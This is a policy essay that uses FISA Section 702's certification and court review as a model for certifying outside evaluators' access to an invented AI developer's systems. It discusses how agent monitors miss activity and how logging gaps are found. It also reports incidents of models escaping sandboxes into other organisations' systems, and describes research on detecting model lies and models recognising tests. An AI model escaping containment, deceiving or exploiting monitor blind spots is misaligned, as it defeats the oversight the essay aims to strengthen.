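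The sunset therefore missed its chosen date for stopping surveillance by nine months, but it worked better as a source of bargaining power. Members of Congress who wanted a warrant requirement could vote against renewal without causing a sudden loss of intelligence, which probably made it easier to refuse. The transitional clause can't be the whole explanation, because Congress had the same protection in earlier years and renewed the law every time. The dispute over Pulte and the Republican split seem to explain why it didn't do so this time.

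Officials can also seek a new certification shortly before a sunset and keep their authority for almost a year after it, whatever Congress decides. Congress partly addressed this in its 2024 renewal, which required officials to seek new orders within 90 days so that the new rules would apply soon. This held even if the court had already approved a certification that year. A similar clause could make a lapse take effect after 90 days instead of nine months.

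A sunset clause can also end a safeguard before it ends the power that the safeguard limits. The 2024 law required the Justice Department to audit every FBI search of Section 702 data for information about an American, but only for two years at most. That requirement was therefore due to end by 20 April 2026, almost eleven months before the authority to collect ends.

All of this depends on the president accepting the result. In June, two senior Republican senators asked the Secretary of State to have the agencies look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order to fill the gap. The Bush administration had already run its surveillance programme outside FISA after the attacks of 2001.

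A sunset on AI evaluators' access would have the opposite effect from Section 702's. When Section 702 expires, the agencies that conduct the surveillance lose their power, so they have a strong reason to seek renewal and perhaps to accept reforms in exchange. If evaluators' access expired, the company under examination would be free of them, and it could bring this about just by responding slowly. A yearly term makes sense for evaluators only if their access continues while a renewal is pending.

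### An invented certification for evaluators

The rest of this section sets up an example in which the developer, people and documents are invented. Northmoor develops frontier models, and its staff use AI agents for much of their programming and research. Six evaluators from an outside nonprofit will work in Northmoor's offices during 2027 under a yearly certification.

The certification has three categories, taken from the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for embedded assessments, though they do not propose a certification like this one.

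- **Agent monitoring.** Evaluators examine whether Northmoor's monitors cover what its agents do, flag harmful behaviour and lead staff to respond.
- **Agent permissions and containment.** They examine which restrictions the agents work under and whether the agents can get around them.
- **Model alignment.** They test whether models show such behaviour as deception at any stage of training or use, and whether present methods of preventing it are likely to work for more capable models.

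Charnock and colleagues chose these areas because they are central to the risks of a company's internal AI use, seem feasible to assess soon and are hard to examine from outside. Recent events support the choice. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face and three incidents at Anthropic in which models under test reached the internet through misconfigured environments and got into other organisations' systems. One of Meta's models reportedly did something similar in August.

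Two people sign the certification. The lead evaluator swears that the team's only purpose is to assess safety. This is stricter than Section 702's "significant purpose" requirement, because an evaluator with a side business could learn a great deal in Northmoor's offices. The company's senior safety executive swears that the description of its systems is accurate and that nobody has moved a relevant system out of the evaluators' reach. A body independent of both signers reviews the certification before access begins.

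The entry for agent monitoring reads as follows.

| Item | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To find out whether monitoring covers all consequential activity by Northmoor's internal agents, flags harmful activity reliably and leads staff to act on the flags |
| Systems covered | Every system that decides which agent activity Northmoor records, scores, flags or reviews; the logs and transcripts that these systems use or produce; anything that replaces them during the year. Evaluators may run test agents against these systems |
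| Exclusions | Model weights, personnel files, customers' accounts and commercial plans. Evaluators may not select a permitted record in order to learn about an excluded subject |
| Term | 1 January to 31 December 2027. If either signatory files for renewal by 1 December, access continues until the reviewing body decides |
| Events that force early review | An agent escapes its sandbox or enters an outside system without permission; Northmoor replaces a monitor or exempts a group of agents from it; Northmoor gives agents a new kind of power, such as starting training runs; evaluators report that the wording keeps them from evidence they need |

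The second sentence of the exclusions adapts the ban on reverse targeting. An evaluator may read an agent's transcript to see why the monitor missed something, but not because the agent was working on an unreleased product. As with the brother in Islamabad, the act looks the same in both cases, so the recorded reason has to distinguish them.

Either signatory can file for renewal, so Northmoor can't end the access by withholding a signature. It also shouldn't be able to prevent an early review by withholding information. Northmoor will usually be the first to know that a monitor has changed or an agent has escaped, so it must report such events within seven days. The evaluators keep their access during the review because they are most useful after an incident.

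The text names no servers, files or model versions, much as a Section 702 certification names no facilities. A flaw that METR found when it tested Anthropic's monitoring in March 2026 shows why. Changing a single setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Nobody could have listed that setting beforehand, but the words "every system that decides which agent activity Northmoor records" would cover it.

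### What breadth does to the approval

Suppose the entry had covered "all records and systems relevant to the safe use of AI agents at Northmoor". That would include the flawed setting, but also a sales team's plans for a new agent and an engineer's private complaint about deadlines, since rushed work is arguably a safety matter. A reviewer who approved that wording would not know what the evaluators were going to read, and would in effect be approving six people and trusting their judgement.

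A very narrow entry might cover "version 4 of the coding-agent monitor and the sessions it flagged between October and December 2026". The reviewer would then know exactly what the evaluators will see, but the evaluators could no longer answer the question they came to investigate.

Say Northmoor's agents completed a million work sessions in those three months. In 50 of them an agent did something harmful. The monitor flagged 2,000 sessions, including 20 of the harmful ones. From the flagged sessions alone, the evaluators can work out how many alarms were justified:

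20 / 2,000 = 1%.

They can't work out how much of the harmful activity the monitor caught:

20 / 50 = 40%.

The 30 sessions the monitor missed are all outside the certified category. A report based on the narrow wording could truthfully state that the monitor found 20 real problems, without indicating that it missed more than half of all the problems.

Access to the other 998,000 sessions would help less than one might expect. If the evaluators read 10,000 of them at random, they should expect to find

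10,000 × 30 / 998,000 ≈ 0.3

harmful sessions, which most likely means none. A better method is to stage harmful sessions and count how many the monitor flags. With 200 staged sessions and a true detection rate of 40%, the estimate would usually fall within about seven percentage points of the truth, provided that the staged sessions resemble real ones. This is why the certified text permits test agents as well as access to records. A category that covers only documents would rule out the most informative test, however generously it defined the documents.

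Section 702's categories are closer to the broad wording. The court can learn from "Foreign governments and related entities" roughly what the agencies are interested in, but very little about whose messages they will collect. Six evaluators can't approach the scale of that programme by reading alone, so a fairly broad category is less dangerous when they use it. That limit is weaker now that evaluators can give a million transcripts to their own AI agents.

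## Review by a court before collection begins

The FISA Court's yearly review deals mostly with the rules attached to a certification, because a judge has little to approve or refuse in a category like "foreign governments and related entities." In 2011 and again in 2016, the government told the court that the National Security Agency (NSA) had long been collecting or searching messages in ways the judges had not approved.

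### What the judge rules on

Under the U.S. Code, the judge has to confirm that the certification contains all its required elements, but doesn't have to find that the sworn statements in it are true.

The judge reviews the procedures more closely, and decides whether the targeting procedures are reasonably designed to do what the officials have sworn they do. Minimisation procedures must limit what agencies acquire, keep and share about Americans, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. Separate procedures govern searches of the collected data.

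The judge also decides whether the procedures satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The court has held that this kind of collection needs no warrant, so the test is whether it is reasonable, given the importance of the government's aim, the size of the intrusion and the strength of the safeguards. Judges consider both the written rules and how agencies have followed them. To assess compliance, they use quarterly reports and notices of individual errors, all of which the government writes.

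The court doesn't rule on any single target.

The judge has 30 days to rule, and can take longer for good cause if the delay is consistent with national security. If the procedures fall short, the judge orders the government to correct them within 30 days or stop the collection, whichever the government chooses. Until the government corrects the procedures, it generally can't use information about Americans that it obtained under the defective part.

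Only the government can appeal a ruling on a certification, first to a three-judge Court of Review and then possibly to the Supreme Court. Collection can continue during the appeal, but the Court of Review must decide within 60 days whether any of the ordered corrections should take effect before it rules. In March 2026 the FISA Court objected to tools that agencies use to filter raw Section 702 data, and the government had until 16 April to fix the problem or appeal. The Justice Department planned to appeal, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ to appeal intelligence court ruling over use of spying power* (2026).

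If the FISA Court wrongly approves something, nobody in the case has a reason to appeal. The court can send a question of law to the Court of Review on its own initiative, but a judge would first have to doubt the answer.

### The outside advisers

No lawyer for the people under surveillance takes part in the review. To make up for this, the court can appoint amici curiae ("friends of the court"), outside advisers who qualify for access to the secret material. The U.S. Code requires a list of at least five eligible advisers. For a Section 702 certification, the court must appoint at least one unless it finds that this would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. The court normally has 30 days to finish its review, or up to 60 if it appoints an adviser.

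Amici address only the issues the judge gives them and see the documents the judge considers relevant. They have no power to appeal or to inspect an agency's computers.

The amici's recent assignments on Section 702 have mostly been about law. According to ODNI, the court appointed amici in July 2024, four days after the government filed amended certifications, to answer specific questions about the new statute. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2025 Section 702 Certification ABC Memorandum Opinion* (2025) records that the court chose Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo for the following year's review. ODNI explains that they had to assess how the government's reading of the law in its separate drug certification would affect the other procedures.

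An amicus who argues against the government may affect the court's decision. According to ODNI, an amicus took part in the January 2025 case in which the court refused an FBI application, though the application was for an individual order and the judge might have refused it anyway. The court may also appoint people or organisations for their technical expertise. That power would have been useful in 2011, when the court's main problem was that it didn't know what the NSA's equipment did.

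### The domestic messages of 2011

The NSA gets most of its Section 702 internet messages from companies that run email and similar services. In 2011 about 9% came from "upstream" collection, in which the agency's devices intercept traffic on the internet's main cables. The devices searched this traffic for targets' selectors and picked up messages to and from a target, as well as "about" messages, which only mentioned the target's address. The court knew about this collection and had approved it within limits.

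The judges did not know that the devices copied whole "transactions". A transaction is a bundle of data that a computer handles as a unit, and it may contain many messages. Someone who opens a webmail inbox, for example, may load parts of dozens of emails at once. If one of those parts contained a target's address, the NSA could receive all of them.

The NSA had collected transactions since before the court first approved collection under Section 702 in 2008. The court had since approved the programme in eight proceedings on the understanding that the agency acquired individual messages. The government corrected this in a letter titled a "clarification" on 2 May 2011, less than two weeks after it began filing for renewal. Judge John Bates sent the government written questions and extended the deadline three times, while collection continued.

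In August the NSA gave Bates the results of a sample. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* of 3 October 2011, the agency had collected about 13.25 million transactions upstream between January and June. Its staff drew 50,440 at random and examined them by hand. Of these, 5,081 contained more than one message, and ten of those included a message that was wholly domestic, with the sender and all recipients in the United States. Scaled up to the full six months, that gives

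10 / 50,440 × 13.25 million ≈ 2,600 transactions.

Because the NSA was extrapolating from only ten cases, it gave a range of 996 to 4,965. Bates doubled that range and rounded it to 2,000–10,000 a year.

This left out the other 90% of transactions, which contained only one message. The NSA's filters were supposed to exclude domestic traffic, but a message between two Americans can travel through a foreign server, and if it mentioned a target's address the devices would collect it. The reviewers had stopped looking at a transaction as soon as they saw that it held a single message. When Bates raised this, the NSA supplied no estimate, but argued that domestic messages should be no more common there than among the bundles. He used the agency's argument to calculate a ceiling:

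10 / 5,081 ≈ 0.197%

0.197% × 11.925 million ≈ 23,000 in six months, or about 46,000 a year.

So the opinion's finding that the NSA was acquiring "tens of thousands" of wholly domestic messages a year rests mostly on an upper limit. The true figure could have been much lower, but it could also have been higher, because the reviewers couldn't tell whether another 224 of the bundles contained domestic messages. That is more than 20 times the number of bundles in which they found one. Bates thought few of the 224 did, but refused to assume that none did.

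The sample matters more for showing that the NSA's upstream collection contained wholly domestic messages than for the exact total. The government had previously maintained that the NSA had never found one, but analysts looking for foreign intelligence had little reason to notice them.

Bates's legal findings were mixed. He held that the targeting procedures complied with the statute, which forbids collecting a domestic message only if the agency *knows* at the time that it is domestic. The NSA knew that it was collecting thousands of such messages, but its devices couldn't identify a particular message as domestic when collecting it. Bates wrote that the agency had "circumvented the spirit" of the law but not its wording. Such a rule is a poor model for others, because an organisation can comply more easily if it can't see what it is collecting.

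The minimisation procedures failed review because the NSA proposed to keep most of the bundles for at least five years without marking them, even after an analyst had read one and found an unrelated American's emails inside. The government argued that the protected messages were a tiny share of the total, but Bates replied that tens of thousands a year was still a very large number. He also found that the procedures, as the NSA proposed to apply them to the bundles, violated the Fourth Amendment.

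Bates added in a footnote that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed a "substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection programme. The other two concerned bulk records of phone calls and of internet communications. NSA staff had routinely searched the phone records without meeting the court's standard, despite repeated assurances that they met it. Nearly every internet record included data that the court had not authorised. Bates did not accuse anyone of lying, but even three honest mistakes of that size would show that the agency's descriptions of its own systems were unreliable.

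The government submitted new rules, and on 30 November the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that they corrected the faults. The NSA would isolate the riskiest bundles and delete unneeded ones after two years. Analysts also had to document certain decisions, which the court expected would help later audits. They could not search upstream data using an American's name, address or other identifier.

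### The searches disclosed in 2016

NSA analysts broke that last rule, and the court didn't learn how often until October 2016. The government had filed that year's certifications in September, and Judge Rosemary Collyer held a hearing on 4 October, where nobody told her that the NSA's inspector general and its compliance office had been reviewing forbidden searches. Government lawyers told the court about the searches orally on 24 October and in writing two days later, on the day her review was due to end.

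The inspector general had examined only January to March 2015, one set of Americans' identifiers, and some of the systems that held upstream data. Early results from other reviews suggested the problem was widespread in every period examined. The published version of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) redacts the numbers of searches and analysts.

Collyer attributed the government's failure to mention the reviews at the earlier hearing to an institutional "lack of candor" on the NSA's part, and called the matter "a very serious Fourth Amendment issue". ODNI's *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications* describes the searches as inadvertent. That is plausible for many of them, since some search tools included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to opt out. But the design of a search tool can't explain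 why the government didn't mention the reviews.

In January 2017 the NSA still couldn't list every system that analysts might have used for such searches. The government asked for an extension until 26 May, but Collyer gave it until 28 April. On 30 March the government proposed ending "about" collection entirely. The NSA would acquire upstream messages only if they were to or from a target, and a bundle only if the target was the person using the account. It would also destroy the upstream data it had collected up to mid-March, which might take a year.

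In the same filing, the government asked to lift the ban on searching upstream data with Americans' identifiers. Collyer agreed on 26 April. She reasoned that the ban had existed because of the "about" messages and the worst bundles, which the NSA would no longer collect.

### Control or dependence

Defenders of the court can point to large changes that followed its objections. The NSA began keeping upstream data for less time, and later gave up a kind of collection it had used for years. Even emptywheel's blog post *The Problems with Rosemary Collyer's Shitty Upstream 702 Opinion* grants that the court has long exercised some control over the executive, at times by stricter standards than criminal courts apply.

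Critics answer that the court can act only on what the government tells it. According to *FISA Violations*, the court cannot independently verify compliance and must rely on the government to report its own breaches, and judges have repeatedly complained that these reports came late. After the March 2026 approval, Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union called it part of a familiar pattern in which agencies find workarounds and the public learns afterwards, as quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026).

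The two opinions support both sides, because the court was persistent once it knew of a problem but poor at discovering problems. Bates noticed that the NSA's sample had skipped 90% of the transactions and did the calculation that the agency had not done. Collyer refused to accept a remedy for systems that nobody had finished listing. However, the court approved transaction collection for about three years without knowing that it existed, and the rule it relied on in 2011 was failing by early 2015 at the latest. The Brennan Center for Justice notes that Justice Department overseers brought to light a more recent problem, an FBI search tool that the usual records did not capture.

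Yearly renewal probably encourages the government to disclose problems. In both cases it made its disclosure while it had an application before the court, when officials had to vouch for the system again. Two cases don't prove the connection, and either disclosure might have come at that time for other reasons.

The 2017 remedy had a similar weakness. emptywheel complains that Collyer showed no sign of testing whether it worked and never considered appointing an amicus, and argues that the court needs its own technical experts. The government promised to report to the court any forbidden "about" message that the NSA acquired, which is reasonable but again depends on the agency noticing its own mistakes.

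When only the applicant understands the technology, any approving body can compare the rules with the applicant's description of the system, but it can't check that the description is accurate. An oath gives limited protection because the applicant may be wrong without knowing it.

### Who should approve access to an AI company

In the AI version, the developer would describe the system and the evaluators would examine it. The NSA's incomplete description led the FISA Court to approve more collection than it realised, whereas a developer's incomplete description would probably leave evaluators with less access than the approver intended. The evaluators would have a reason to challenge the description, which no party to the FISA Court's proceedings has, but they may know too little to do so before their access begins.

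Three kinds of body could do the approving. The comparison below is a matter of design, and describes no existing scheme.

| Approver | What it could verify for itself | What it would have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist court | Whether the terms fit the law, who has sworn to them, and whether their answers are consistent | How the systems work, unless it appoints its own engineers |
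| Regulator | Live systems, code and records, if the law lets its engineers in; one company's account against another's | Whether the company's list of systems is complete |
| Accredited private body | Whatever the developer has agreed by contract to open, including live tests | The list of systems, and anything outside the contract |

A court would be the most independent reviewer. FISA Court judges serve for up to seven years and can't be reappointed, so they have little to gain from pleasing the government. Judges are good at settling disputes, such as whether a developer may exclude its plans for an unreleased product from what evaluators can see. But they are poorly suited to checking whether a monitoring system records what its owner thinks it records.

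A regulator with engineers and a legal right of entry would be best at that, because it could visit several companies and would soon recognise an unusual gap in one company's description. But it would need a statute, and it would have to recruit from the same small group of people that developers and evaluators want to hire. A government that wants its national companies to move quickly may also put pressure on it.

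An accredited private body could start soonest, because a contract would be enough. But if Northmoor, the invented developer from the previous section, chose and paid its own approver, an approver that found too many problems might not get the work next year. To avoid this, the accrediting body could assign approvers in rotation and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to. It would also have to keep evaluators from approving one another's access, a real danger when METR took part in five of this year's eight embedded assessments.

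The best long-term arrangement is probably a regulator that approves and tests, with appeals to a court. Both signatories should be able to appeal, whereas under Section 702 only the government can. Section 702 also lets collection continue during an appeal, which favours the intelligence agencies. That rule is worth copying for evaluators' access because it would remove a developer's incentive to appeal just to gain time.

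### Northmoor's approver runs a test

In the invented example, an accredited private body reviews Northmoor's certification, since no other kind of reviewer could be ready by January 2027 without a new law. It has 30 days to complete the review. Northmoor's safety executive has sworn that the company records all of its AI agents' work sessions. The category for agent monitoring depends on that statement, because evaluators can't examine unrecorded sessions.

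To check for gaps, the approver looks for a second record that Northmoor keeps for another purpose. Asking Northmoor would not be enough, because it could honestly say it knows of no gaps even if some exist, just as the government could honestly say before the 2011 sample that the NSA had found no domestic messages. Northmoor's finance staff track the computing power every session uses in order to charge each team, and their billing records for the last three months list about a million sessions.

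The approver's engineers draw 3,000 sessions at random and check whether each appears in the monitoring logs. They need only session numbers and times, so they don't read transcripts. A program can do the matching in an afternoon.

Twelve of the 3,000 sessions, or 0.4%, are missing from the logs. At that rate, about 4,000 of the million would be missing, though allowing for chance the true number is probably between 2,000 and 7,000. All twelve come from agents that maintain Northmoor's training computers. An engineer had moved those agents the previous spring to a new account that the logging system doesn't cover, which the safety executive hadn't known.

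The approver gives Northmoor a choice instead of refusing the certification. The choice is modelled on the FISA Court's orders, but without the option to stop. The company must either add the missing agents to the logs or let the evaluators watch them another way, and its executive must swear to a corrected description. Northmoor extends the logging. The approver then draws 3,000 sessions from the following week, finds them all in the logs, and signs.

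That clean result has limits. If one session in a thousand were still missing, a sample of 3,000 would contain no missing session with probability

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05.

The approver can therefore be fairly confident that the gap is now below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 unrecorded sessions every three months. It states that figure in the approval so that nobody later mistakes it for a guarantee that the logs are complete.

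The billing records could have gaps too, and they belong to Northmoor. To check them, the approver arranges for 60 extra sessions to run under ordinary staff accounts in different teams, without telling the finance staff which ones they are. All 60 appear in the bills. If billing missed 5% or more of such sessions, there would be at least a 95% chance that at least one of the 60 would be missing. Both checks would miss an agent running on computers that Northmoor doesn't bill to any team, so the approver also asks for an inventory of Northmoor's machines and compares it with the company's electricity use.

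## Individual decisions inside an approved category

Choosing a target under an approved certification always starts with the NSA's targeting procedures, which cover what an analyst must establish about a person, what to write down and when to stop targeting them. The version the NSA (2023) released has many passages blacked out. In 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the year's targeting procedures were identical to ones it had already approved, so the steps probably change little from year to year.

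### From a lead to a target

Suppose an analyst reads an intelligence report that contains the email address of the foreign ministry adviser from the first section. The address matters because analysts can't target a name or a keyword, according to an official flow chart titled *Section 702*.

The analyst first has to establish that the adviser is abroad. The evidence can come from the report itself, from location records already in the agency's databases, or from further checks that are redacted in the published text. Any one of these can be enough.

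The adviser must also be a foreigner, but the analyst doesn't have to prove it. If nothing specific is known about the nationality of someone who seems to be abroad, the procedures presume that the person is not American. But if someone is known to have held a green card, which gives permanent residence in the United States, the NSA must treat that person as an American until it obtains either a court order revoking the status or the official form giving it up.

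The expected intelligence must also concern a foreign power or territory that the certification covers, and facts about this particular adviser must support that expectation. A job advising the minister might be enough, but a job in the ministry's canteen probably wouldn't be.

The analyst then fills in a database entry, citing the evidence that the adviser is abroad, for instance by report number, so that a later reviewer can look it up. The analyst also names the foreign power concerned and explains why the adviser is expected to have the intelligence. The NSA procedures require a citation only for the adviser's location, though the intelligence value is often the more debatable judgement.

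In the flow chart, two senior analysts check the request, and either can refuse it. The procedures themselves require only that someone verify, before approval, that the entry contains the necessary citations, which a reviewer could do without opening the cited reports. For some accounts, the NSA also asks the FBI to collect the messages, and the FBI applies its own targeting procedures. According to ODNI's *29th Semiannual Assessment of Compliance with Procedures and Guidelines* (2025), the FBI approves the vast majority of these requests because they have already passed the NSA's test.

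The Justice Department reviews every targeting decision only after it is made. It conducts joint reviews with ODNI about every two months, so the agency could collect weeks of messages under a mistaken decision before anyone outside the agency notices.

Suppose the adviser later flies to New York for a conference. Once the NSA learns that he is in the United States, it must stop collecting from all his targeted accounts and phone numbers without delay and report the matter within five business days. The same applies if it learns that he is American. Analysts check the messages they collect for signs of either, but only as their "requirements and priorities" allow, so they might not read the message about his flight until he has landed.

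Removing a target from collection too late is a regular error. Sometimes an analyst stops collection from one of a target's accounts and overlooks another. ODNI found that in a quarter of the late removals that affected Americans in the second half of 2022, analysts kept researching whether the person was American when they should have stopped collecting at once.

### How many errors a low rate allows

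From June 2021 to November 2024, the NSA's compliance rate for targeting was at least 99.82% and the FBI's at least 99.96%. These are the latest published figures, from the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). The board's staff issued the report without a vote because the board lacked a quorum.

The NSA's error rate was therefore at most 0.18% in any six-month period. The calculation is

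error rate = targeting incidents in the period / average number of selectors under collection.

Incidents include wrongly chosen selectors, late removals, missing documentation, late notifications and collection from accounts that nobody had targeted. The average number of selectors is classified. As a rough stand-in, the 350,000 or so targets of 2025 give

0.18% × 350,000 = 630 incidents in six months.

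The real number could be well above or below that. Many targets use several selectors, which would raise it, but the 350,000 covers a whole year, while the official average covers what is under collection on a typical day. A single late removal can also involve several selectors.

The choice of denominator also affects the rate. Suppose an agency has 300,000 selectors under collection, adds 60,000 in six months and makes 540 errors in adding them. The official method gives 540 / 300,000 = 0.18%. The share of new decisions that went wrong is 540 / 60,000 = 0.9%, five times as high. The published figures don't show the actual gap between the two rates.

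Errors also come in clusters. Most of the wrongly chosen selectors in the report on late 2022 came from one office that had misunderstood part of the procedures. The selectors' users were all foreigners abroad, but the office hadn't established enough reason to expect relevant intelligence from them. In early 2018, another office had pushed up the error rate by misunderstanding a software tool. Colleagues who share a misunderstanding are unlikely to catch the errors it causes when they check each other's work.

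Few of the known errors involve Americans. For late 2022, ODNI put the rate of such errors at 0.0008% for wrongly chosen selectors and 0.0013% for late removals. By the same rough scaling as before, that is about seven incidents in six months.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff conclude that the agencies overwhelmingly do not target Americans, "even inadvertently or mistakenly", but the error figures don't support so strong a claim. An analyst who targets an American while reasonably believing he is a foreigner has followed the procedures, so the mistake isn't counted as a targeting error. The count also leaves out errors that nobody found.

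*Is FISA 702 A Domestic Surveillance Program* (2026), by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance, objects to the standard itself. It argues that a looser standard is easier to comply with, so 99.82% compliance would be a much greater achievement under FISA's original test.

### What an evaluator's request would contain

In the AI version, an evaluator would write an access request under a certified category, stating the question, the internals needed to answer it, why less access would not be enough, and the time required. Both this request and the AI certification are proposed designs.

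Section 702 does not require officials to show that other methods would fail, but the AI version should require evaluators to explain why less access would not be enough. Deeper access exposes more of the developer's secrets, and writing the explanation makes evaluators work out what they need. However, it also gives the developer something to dispute in every request, which could bring back the case-by-case bargaining that a standing authorisation is meant to end.

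The procedure can limit this. A second evaluator checks the request and sends it to the developer, and access begins after two working days unless the developer objects. The developer may object only that the request falls outside the category, or that a specific lesser form of access, which it must name, would be enough to answer the same question. If it does, the body that approved the certification has five working days to decide, though most requests should never reach that stage.

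A request should list the time required separately because evaluators have often had too little. Charnock and colleagues found that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest assessments take more than 20 business days. The request should also name the model version, and the developer should keep that version available until the work ends. Otherwise, an update could make the results impossible to check.

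Access should end reliably. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts like those used in other industries, which expire automatically and give each person only the access their role requires. Evaluators would also have to give up access early once they had answered their question, much as the NSA must stop targeting someone when the facts that justified the targeting change.

### Measuring how much access a question needs

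Evaluators can easily claim that less access would be insufficient, and developers can deny it. The three auditing tasks that Goyal and colleagues gave to small neural networks show how to test such claims. The researchers varied access, queries and computing power, measuring computing power by the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the auditing network.

The auditor's access increased in steps. At the lowest level, the auditor saw only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer (or, for language models, a summary of the word probabilities). Later levels added the activations of the hidden layers between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times so that chance differences in the data or starting values would not decide the result.

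| Task | Models audited | Queries | Parameters in the auditing network | Gain from deeper access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | Error smaller by 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Detect an answer that really belongs to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Detection score up from about 0.50 to 0.69 on average |
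| Detect lies | Four open language models | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Detection score up by 0.13 with one hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer |

In the fairness task, the auditor estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, and a larger network cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Deeper access added little, as one would expect, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, and an auditor who can already see those mainly needs more of them.

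In the manipulation task, the dishonest developer chose a substitute input that flipped the answer but left the model's confidence about the same. The detection score is the probability that the auditor rates a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Auditors who saw only the answers scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. Seeing the raw score as well raised the detection score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the layer nearest the input 0.05. With all of these, auditors averaged 0.69 and still missed a lot of manipulation.

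Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true, sometimes under hidden instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got a statement wrong under those instructions but right without them. The useful layer was the one closest to the output. With that layer, the average score was 0.92 from 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000, compared with 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without any hidden layers.

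Mistral was an exception. It continued to benefit from deeper layers, and more transcripts could make up for missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model may therefore be wrong for another.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. Training on more transcripts often lowered scores on these unfamiliar lies slightly, probably because the detectors had fit peculiarities of the training examples. Evaluators looking for deception in a frontier model rarely know in advance what form it will take, so 0.67 is the more relevant figure.

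The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs each, and the third task used one kind of benchmark on four open models. The study also didn't cover access to weights, training data or logs. Its scores are minimums for each level of access, since a better auditing method might get more out of the same information. A developer who cites the fairness result to refuse a request may therefore be relying on a method that failed to use the extra layers well.

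The approach is more useful than any of these numbers. A developer and its evaluators could repeat the experiment on an older model to which both have full access, and see how much each kind of access helps answer a given question. They would need examples with known answers, such as planted lies. The results might not carry over fully to a newer model, but they would give the approving body some evidence to go on.

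### Two requests at Northmoor

In the invented example, the evaluators file two requests in February 2027, and Northmoor objects to both.

| Entry | First request | Second request |
|---|---|---|
| Certified category | Model alignment | Agent monitoring |
| Question | Does the newest internal model behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests? | Does the monitor catch harmful acts as often in research work as in routine programming? |
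| Internals needed | Power to read and change activations in the finished model and three checkpoints, on Northmoor's servers | The monitor's activations on 400 staged sessions, half of each kind |
| Why less would not do | Good behaviour looks the same from outside whether or not the model has recognised the test | Activations may show why the monitor misses some acts |
| Time required | 15 working days | 5 working days |
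| Decision | Granted in full | The monitor's scores only, but on 4,000 sessions over 8 working days |

On the first request, Northmoor offers ten times as many prompts instead of the activations, and the approver rejects the offer. With more prompts, the evaluators could measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests, but they want to know whether it would behave the same way elsewhere. They plan to find an internal pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour gets worse. Suppressing any pattern might damage the model, so they will also suppress random patterns of the same strength for comparison. The checkpoints should show when in training the pattern first appeared.

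The manipulation experiment supports the decision only loosely, since a small classifier with a dishonest owner is very different from a language model that recognises a test. Goyal and colleagues cite an exercise closer to Northmoor's case, in which teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send prompts did not.

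The second request has a flaw that the second evaluator should have caught. Its question is whether the monitor does worse on research work, but its reason for needing activations is about why. The answer to the question is a difference between two averages, as in the fairness task. Suppose the monitor catches 40% of harmful acts in research work and 50% in routine programming. With 200 sessions of each kind, the margin of error on the difference is

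1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 200) ≈ 0.10,

or about ten percentage points, as large as the gap itself. With 2,000 sessions of each kind, the margin shrinks to about three points. The approver therefore refuses the activations and has Northmoor supply the computing power for 4,000 sessions.

It adds the condition that the evaluators base the sessions on several hundred different scenarios, because thousands of small variations on a few would contain much less information than the formula assumes. If the monitor turns out to miss more in research work, the evaluators can file a new request to find out why, and they may then need the activations.

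## Directives and the duty to comply

The messages that analysts want are on private companies' servers and cables. To get them, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence send a company a directive, which is a written order to help with collection under a certification.

### What a company receives

Under the U.S. Code, a company that receives a directive must immediately provide all the "information, facilities, or assistance" needed for the collection. It must also keep the collection secret and disrupt the target's service as little as possible. If it wants to keep records of its help, it must store them under security procedures approved by the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence.

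A directive can stay in use as long as the certification runs. The agencies send the company selectors, such as the foreign ministry adviser's email address, and can add more without a new order. The company doesn't see the analyst's reasons for choosing a selector.

The government pays a company for this help at the prevailing rate, and the law bars lawsuits against the company for obeying a directive. The professor in Ohio who wrote to the adviser therefore can't sue her email provider for handing over her message. These terms leave a company little reason to resist a directive except principle and reputation.

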